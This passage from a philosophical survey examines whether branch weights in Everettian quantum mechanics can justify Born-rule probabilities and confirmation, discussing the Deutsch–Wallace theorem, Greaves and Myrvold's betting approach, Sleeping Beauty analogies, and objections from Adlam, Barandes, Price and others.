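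Greaves and Myrvold argue that a claim about which bets are rational doesn't imply anything about what will happen. Suppose a man thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of an afterlife in which anyone who bet on it receives a million pounds and anyone who bet against it receives one pound. He should bet on the afterlife, since he can't collect any winnings without one. If he then learns there is no afterlife, he has no reason to think his estimate was wrong.

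We could add a rule against bets that conflict with good inductive evidence. But Dawid and Thébault imagine a radioactive isotope whose decays consistently follow a statistical rule, *R*, other than the Born rule. The theorem forbids betting by *R*, and the new rule forbids betting by the Born rule, so no rational bet is left, although any sensible experimenter would bet by *R*. When the data fit the Born rule, ordinary induction already supports betting by it. So the theorem seems either to conflict with the evidence or to be redundant.

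They think Greaves and Myrvold avoid this problem, because their agent learns the weights from the data. Frequencies that refuted ordinary quantum mechanics would also refute the combination of Everett's theory with Born-rule weights. But this requires adding a rule that connects the theory to observation, although Everettians had hoped to add nothing to the equations. Worse, one could adjust the rule to fit any statistics without changing the rest of the theory.

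Dawid and Thébault compare this to removing Newton's force law from the kinetic theory of gases. The remaining theory could no longer explain how the speeds of gas molecules are distributed. One could still measure the distribution and add it as a separate "module", and the predictions would be as good as before. But Dawid and Thébault think such schemes add almost nothing to our understanding of the world.

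But Dawid and Thébault contrast ordinary predictions with rational bets too sharply. A chance of 0.7 doesn't logically imply any particular frequency either, and they themselves count a statistical theory as refuted when the data would have had a tiny probability if the theory were true. So an Everettian needs a reason to treat tiny weights as the chance theorist treats tiny probabilities, but she doesn't need to deduce the data from her theory, which the chance theorist also can't do.

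### Is the Deutsch–Wallace theorem redundant?

The philosopher James Read partly defended the theorem in 2018. He argued that people who see results far from the Born rule will stop believing Everettian quantum mechanics, and that the theorem, which concerns believers, will then no longer apply to them. Read noticed that this argument fails if believing a theory means having credence 1 in it, because conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1. He suggested that a high enough credence might count as belief.

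March shows that this still leads to a conflict. Suppose a credence of 0.9 is enough for belief. Alice has credence 0.95 in a version of Everettian quantum mechanics that assigns up a weight of 0.7, and 0.05 in a rival that assigns it 0.5. Since her credence in the first theory is high enough for belief, she has to bet as though the number for up were 0.7. But she also has to take the rival into account, which makes the number 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.69.

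March's solution is to read the theorem as a constraint on *conditional* credences. However likely Alice thinks Everettian quantum mechanics is, her credence in up, supposing that the theory is true and the particles are in a certain state, should equal the Born-rule value. Here that value is 0.7, and her overall credence of 0.69 no longer conflicts with it. If she now sees 30 ups in 100 measurements, her credence that the theory and the assumed state are both correct falls from 0.95 to about one in seven billion. She can still say that up would have weight 0.7 if the theory were true. As with any theory, only someone certain of it from the start would keep the same credence.

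This seems to answer the charge that the theorem conflicts with the evidence, but the charge of redundancy remains. Read thought the theorem mattered mainly to people who believed the theory without any statistical evidence about it, and Harvey Brown and Gal Ben Porath added that such people would be very hard to find. Everyone else can base their bets on the observed frequencies.

March replies that the theorem has another purpose, to make the Born rule a *prediction* of Everettian quantum mechanics. She points out that philosophers use "branch weight" in two senses. Wallace uses it for the squared amplitude, whether or not anyone should care about it, while Greaves and Myrvold use it for the share of concern that a branch should get, whether or not this equals the squared amplitude. Their convergence result is about weights in the second sense. Alice may learn from her measurements that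 up deserves a share of about 0.7, but this is evidence for Everettian quantum mechanics only if the theory implies that the share should be 0.7. Everettians need the Deutsch–Wallace theorem, or something equivalent, to show that it does, and also to show that squared amplitudes aren't like the numbers in Kent's sky.

Alice might find the link by induction, noticing that the shares she has learned keep matching the squared amplitudes and inferring that they always will. March allows that she could extend this inference to kinds of experiment that nobody has performed. But the match would then be a brute fact about the world, which the truth of Everettian quantum mechanics would not explain. The result also matters in practice. If people thought that Born-rule statistics confirmed only de Broglie–Bohm theory, a one-world rival in which particles have definite positions, they would probably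 put more research effort into developing that theory.

March's argument shows what the theorem would contribute if it were sound, but doesn't defend its axioms. She also grants that an Everettian could coherently add the Born rule as a further postulate, and that the theorem would then be redundant. Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, does exactly this. He postulates that squared amplitudes are the objective probabilities of the records that an observer's successors will have, and notes that theories in which the quantum state collapses to a single outcome postulate the Born rule as well. To show that such probabilities make sense even though every record will exist, he imagines dealing four aces to four players. Somebody is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has a probability of 1/4 of getting it. (Baxter acknowledges that the players are already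 distinct before the deal, whereas Alice's successors are not.)

Adlam and Barandes reject this approach because, in Everett's theory, branches and observers emerge from the quantum state through decoherence. Since branches and observers aren't basic ingredients of the theory, their properties have to follow from its basic laws. If you had derived the existence of tables and chairs from chemistry, they say, you couldn't then add an axiom that all the furniture was yellow.

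## Can how much one cared about a branch justify what one believes on it?

Suppose Alice has measured the spin but hasn't looked at the pointer. Greaves's arguments concern what Alice wanted before the measurement. If she could have chosen what each of her successors would believe, she would have had them all follow the extended rule. But she couldn't choose their beliefs, and the successor who hasn't yet looked wants to know what to believe now. Why should she consult the preferences of someone who cared about her before the measurement?

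Greaves credits this objection to the philosopher Tim Maudlin and calls it the "irrelevance of hypothetical predecessors". The predecessors are hypothetical because much of our evidence is older than we are. A physicist born in 1990 can read about a measurement from 1975, but she did not exist in 1975 to care about its branches. Her reason for believing quantum mechanics would then depend on how much a nonexistent person would have cared about them.

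### Greaves's two replies

Greaves first replies that Alice doesn't need the predecessor. After the measurement, Alice is uncertain in the ordinary sense because she doesn't know which branch she is on. She can therefore sensibly have a credence in up, and the only question is why it should be 0.9. Greaves points out that one-world theorists usually accept the Principal Principle without argument, and she thinks it would be a double standard to demand more from Everettians. She adds that the symmetry arguments behind the Deutsch–Wallace theorem could apply directly to Alice's credences. Equal credence in every branch would fail, as equal concern does, because there is no definite number of branches.

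Wallace suggested in 2005 that the symmetry arguments work better before the measurement, when there is no fact about which result will occur. Afterwards there is a fact about what happened on Alice's branch, which breaks the symmetry, as it would in a one-world universe. Greaves is skeptical, but she accepts that if Wallace is right, Maudlin's objection again threatens Wallace's claim that Everettians can justify their probabilities better than others can.

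The first reply also relies on uncertainty, which Greaves wanted her account to do without. Someone who watches the pointer as it moves may never be uncertain about the result. Greaves suggests that if the weights should guide belief after any period of uncertainty, however short, they should also do so when the period shrinks to zero.

But if Alice can justify her credences after the measurement, why does it matter what she would have wanted before it? Greaves's second reply is that the earlier arguments serve as a consistency check. They rule out a conflict in which Alice should want to bind her successors to beliefs that they would reasonably reject. This conflict would have arisen if the naive rule had been the only rational way to update.

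The replies work together, but they weaken the original claim. Greaves set out to show that a solution to the Epistemic Problem *follows* from a solution to the Practical Problem. A consistency check shows only that the two solutions agree, and the first reply supports Alice's credences with a separate argument, even if it is of the same kind.

### Other ways to weigh the branches

Khawaja thinks that Alice should count branches after all. Wallace objects that counting makes beliefs change for no reason. Suppose Alice measures a spin with her eyes shut, and a machine then measures a second particle only if the first came out up. There are two branches after the first measurement and three after the second, two of which have up as the first result. If Alice counts branches at each stage, her credence that the first result was up rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although she has learned nothing.

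Under Khawaja's rule, Indexed Branch-Counting, she counts branches only at the moment when she looks. Her credence should be 1/2 if she looks between the measurements and 2/3 if she waits. This is consistent, but it means that a measurement of one particle can affect what she should believe about another merely because she delayed looking.

The main argument for counting is that people on low-weight branches are as real as anyone else. They have the same nervous systems and feel the same pain, so Khawaja sees no reason to discount their suffering or their mistakes. Weighing by amplitude could require Alice to cause agony for millions of low-weight successors to benefit a few high-weight ones. Khawaja also appeals to exchangeability. Shuffling the observers among the branches doesn't change how many of them see each result, so each arrangement should get equal credence. But every possible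 arrangement keeps those numbers the same, so the requirement amounts to indifference between branches, which someone who thinks weights matter has no reason to accept.

Greaves points out that there is no definite number of branches, but Khawaja replies that vague quantities can still guide belief. If the chance of rain were vague between 0.6 and 0.7, your credence could be equally vague, and Alice could treat the proportion of up branches in the same way. This might work if every reasonable way of dividing the branches gave similar proportions. But Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, says there is no reason to expect the ratios to be even approximately stable as the description gets finer. Alice's vague credence might then cover almost everything from 0 to 1. Khawaja could still insist that no way of dividing the branches supports the Born rule, but a rule that gives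 Alice almost no guidance is a weak alternative to it.

Price describes a heretic who doesn't need to count. She agrees that a particle's state gives up and down equal weight, but she acts as though the weights were 1/3 and 2/3, which are the weights of a different state. In a one-world universe, she could expect to discover her mistake from the frequencies, but in a branching universe every frequency occurs, and she judges the one she sees by her own weights. Her quasi-credence in any particular sequence with 50 ups in 100 measurements is about 360 times smaller than Alice's. The same data can therefore support quantum mechanics for Alice and be strong evidence against it for the heretic.

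Price thinks Everettians need evidence to show whose weights are right, but on Greaves's account the weights determine what the evidence supports. This circularity is the second of the two difficulties he raises for her, and it is why he objects to a Dutch book argument that begins with an agent who already has betting odds. Greaves can avoid the circularity only by assuming that the heretic is irrational, as the Deutsch–Wallace theorem implies.

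### Sleeping Beauty

Price raises another difficulty by defending the naive rule. He argues that Alice should take all her evidence into account, including the fact that the other result occurred on another branch. One could reply that Alice may assume she is a typical observer, so the results she sees are probably like those that most observers see. Price answers that calling an observer "typical" involves comparing numbers of observers, and Greaves and Wallace deny that such comparisons make sense for branches.

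Price's five-day case adapts the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the usual version, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty only on Monday if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the experimenter wakes her on Monday, erases her memory of that waking, and wakes her again on Tuesday. The problem is whether her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, because the coin was fair, or 1/3, because tails produces twice as many wakings.

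In Price's quantum version, one group has a waking on each of five branches. The obvious objection to it is that when the subject wakes, his credence that it's Thursday should be 1/5 whichever group he is in, so learning that it is Thursday can't favor either group. Price agrees, but says that the subject's credence about which group he is in should already have shifted when he woke up, because whatever day it turns out to be, someone in his position was five times as likely to exist on that day if he is in the branching group.

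By the same reasoning, Alice could confirm the many-worlds interpretation without looking at any measurement results. If she started with even odds between stochastic and Everettian quantum mechanics and measured ten spins, each with two equally weighted results, she would have to favor the Everettian theory by 1,024 to 1.

The philosopher Darren Bradley argued in 2011 that this is mistaken because it ignores how Alice gets her evidence. Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, explains Bradley's view and defends part of it. If you fish with a net that can't hold small fish, catching only large ones is no evidence about whether there are small ones. Likewise, Alice's evidence includes both that up occurred and that she learned this by a certain method.

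Bradley treats Alice's observation as a sample from all the observations that exist. In a branching universe there are two observations, up and down, and she gets one at random. If the weights are equal, her probability of finding up is 1/2, the same as in a one-world universe, so the result doesn't favor either theory. Bradley concludes that we don't need quasi-credences to explain how past results support Everettian quantum mechanics, though we might still need them to describe Alice's attitude before a measurement. This account also avoids Maudlin's objection, since it doesn't mention predecessors.

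Wilson finds a gap in Bradley's argument. Bradley shows that Alice can't be certain to find up and also certain to find down, and infers that the two are equally likely. But Alice could have a 0.99 probability of finding up. Bradley seems to rely on Adam Elga's principle that situations in the same world deserve equal credence if the people in them can't tell them apart. Everettians can't accept this in general, because it would require equal credence in up and down even when their weights were 0.9 and 0.1. Wilson instead appeals to the physical symmetry between two branches of equal weight.

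That repairs the argument only when the weights are equal. When they are 0.9 and 0.1, Alice still needs a reason to think she is nine times as likely to be on the up branch. Wilson points to existing arguments for the Born rule to supply that reason. So Bradley's approach can replace quasi-credences, but it doesn't explain why the weights should guide belief.

Bradley also concluded that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2, but Wilson, following Elga, argues for 1/3. The experimenter could toss the coin on Monday night, since he doesn't need the result until Tuesday. If Beauty knew it was Monday, she would know the toss was still to come, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. If it is Tuesday, the coin must have landed tails. Given tails, she has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so the three possible situations are equally likely and her credence in heads should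 be 1/3.

According to Wilson, Alice's credence in branching doesn't rise in the same way because how often Beauty wakes depends on chance, but whether the universe branches does not. Beauty loses track of whether the toss is still open when she falls asleep, while Alice loses track of which branch she is in, which has no bearing on which theory is true. He adds that some Everettians think of branches as parallel histories that were separate all along. On that view Alice never knew which history she was in, so she couldn't lose track of it. Wilson doubts that the choice between the two pictures should affect how well the data support the theory.

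### Can learning where you are tell you what the world is like?

Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, denies that any result can confirm Everettian quantum mechanics over another theory that allows the same result. If Everettian quantum mechanics is true, then when Alice sees up, she learns only which branch she is on. Adlam combines this with the "Relevance-Limiting Thesis", the claim that if you learn only where you are, you shouldn't change your mind about what the world as a whole is like.

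The thesis seems false in general. Suppose you wake up in a hotel with a hundred occupied rooms, knowing that either 99 are red and one is blue, or 99 are blue and one is red. If your room is red, this is surely evidence that most of the rooms are red, even though you have learned only where you are, because somebody was going to wake in a red room either way.

Adlam would reply that you can treat yourself as a random sample of the guests only because we can identify you without mentioning the color of your room. Before a measurement, we can distinguish the Alice who will see up from the Alice who will see down only by their results. This is less of a problem after the measurement. Adlam allows that a thought belongs to a definite branch once the branches have split, so Alice can refer to herself before she looks at the result.

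Adlam defends the thesis by arguing that rules which violate it lead to ballooning credences, where people become ever more confident that they are branching, whatever they see. This does happen if each new copy of Alice gets as much credence as the original had. It doesn't seem to happen under Greaves's rule, though Adlam thinks it does. In the four-theory example, Alice's quasi-credence of 0.25 in Everettian quantum mechanics divides into 0.225 for the up branch and 0.025 for the down branch, which still add to 0.25. Further branching divides these shares again without increasing the total. However, Alice has to turn these shares of concern into credences after the split, the step Maudlin questioned.

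Adlam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that decision theory shows at most that Alice should *act* as though she had certain beliefs. It doesn't follow that she should hold those beliefs, unless believing something is just behaving in the right way. Even then, scientists want an updating method that tends to lead to the truth, and the decision-theoretic proofs don't show that Greaves's rule does this.

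Adlam also denies that critics are applying a double standard. She says that guiding credence is part of what it *means* to be a chance, whereas an amplitude is a physical quantity with its own role in the theory, so connecting it to credence is a substantive claim that needs an argument. This is a real difference, but defining chance as whatever should guide our credences doesn't show that the world contains any such thing. Adlam admits that most probabilistic theories don't explain what their chances are, which she thinks makes them incomplete but not incoherent.

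### Why be rational?

Adlam and Barandes argue that the Deutsch–Wallace axioms presuppose probability, and they extend this charge to every principle of rationality that Everettians might use. On some branches, people who persistently ignore such a principle do very well. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after the character in the sitcom *Seinfeld* who succeeds by doing the opposite of what seems sensible. We can't yet dismiss these people as improbable, so Alice has no reason to assume that she isn't one of them.

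They also reject arguments from symmetry. A dartboard looks the same when you rotate it, but you can infer from this where a dart is likely to land only if people throw darts in a similarly symmetrical way. In an Everettian universe, they say, nobody throws darts at the board. If so, symmetry can't directly support Alice's credences in the way Greaves suggested, and Wilson's repair of Bradley's argument fails too.

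Adlam and Barandes's criticism of Dutch books seems to apply to Greaves's argument too, although they direct it at Wallace and don't discuss Greaves. On some branches the bookmaker dies or forgets to collect, so Alice doesn't lose on every branch. Wallace has suggested that branches of extremely low weight may not be robust enough to count as real. Adlam and Barandes reply that this would require a cutoff, and that the theory doesn't provide one.

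This is a problem for anyone who treats a Dutch book as a practical threat, but Greaves treats it as a sign that Alice's attitudes are incoherent. Alice's prices conflict whether or not a bookmaker survives to collect, and bookmakers can also die in one-world universes. The more serious problem for Greaves is the assumption that Alice should set her prices by branch weight.

Greaves's epistemic-utility argument involves no payments, so it avoids the problem of unpaid bets, but it still depends on the branch weights. If Everettian quantum mechanics is true, the extended rule makes Alice's successor on the down branch less accurate, since it lowers her credence in the true theory. Greaves can accept this because the down branch has a weight of only 0.1. Adlam and Barandes would ask why a low weight makes the successor's error matter less. Greaves's conditional claim still holds, because it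 assumes that weights should guide concern, but Adlam and Barandes deny that anyone could justify this assumption.

### Postulating the probabilities

Baxter postulates a law that makes squared amplitudes the probabilities of an observer's future records. This law doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. A physicist can apply it to experiments from before she was born, so Maudlin's objection doesn't arise.

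Adlam and Barandes argue that a probability requires some process that selects one outcome. Baxter replies that "the result is up" can mean either that an up record exists somewhere or that a particular observer's record is up. In a one-world universe these are true or false together. In an Everettian universe an up record certainly exists, but an observer can still wonder whether hers is up. Suppose she sleeps through a measurement and wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result, with a sealed record beside her. She doesn't know which result is on her record, and she would be just as ignorant if another observer were in the other room. Baxter adds that selection doesn't explain the Born rule either, because a process that selects one outcome could follow any distribution.

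He also responds to their comparison of Baxter's law to an axiom that all furniture is yellow. Color is a physical property, he argues, so such an axiom would change the furniture, whereas Baxter's law leaves the records as they are and is an interpretation of weights that the quantum state has already fixed.

Adlam and Barandes say that only very rare branches have the regularities the Born rule predicts. Baxter points out that this assumes every sequence of results should count equally. If up has weight 0.9 and down 0.1, sequences with 85 to 95 ups in 100 measurements are only about 2 in 10 trillion of all sequences but have about 94% of the total weight. Under Baxter's law, Alice should expect to see one of them. To compare two possible laws, she can ask how probable each makes the sequence she recorded.

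Baxter shows that such a law is consistent and that Alice could use it just as a collapse theorist uses chances. But the sealed-record example concerns uncertainty after the universe has branched, while his law also covers what Alice should expect beforehand. Price had also asked, in response to an earlier proposal to assume the Born rule, what would make that assumption *correct*. Baxter and the heretic could agree about the quantum state and about every record on every branch, and still disagree about the probabilities. Baxter can reply that collapse theorists haven't explained what makes their chances correct either. But in a collapse theory, different chances would tend to produce different histories, whereas in an Everettian universe the same histories exist whichever law is true.
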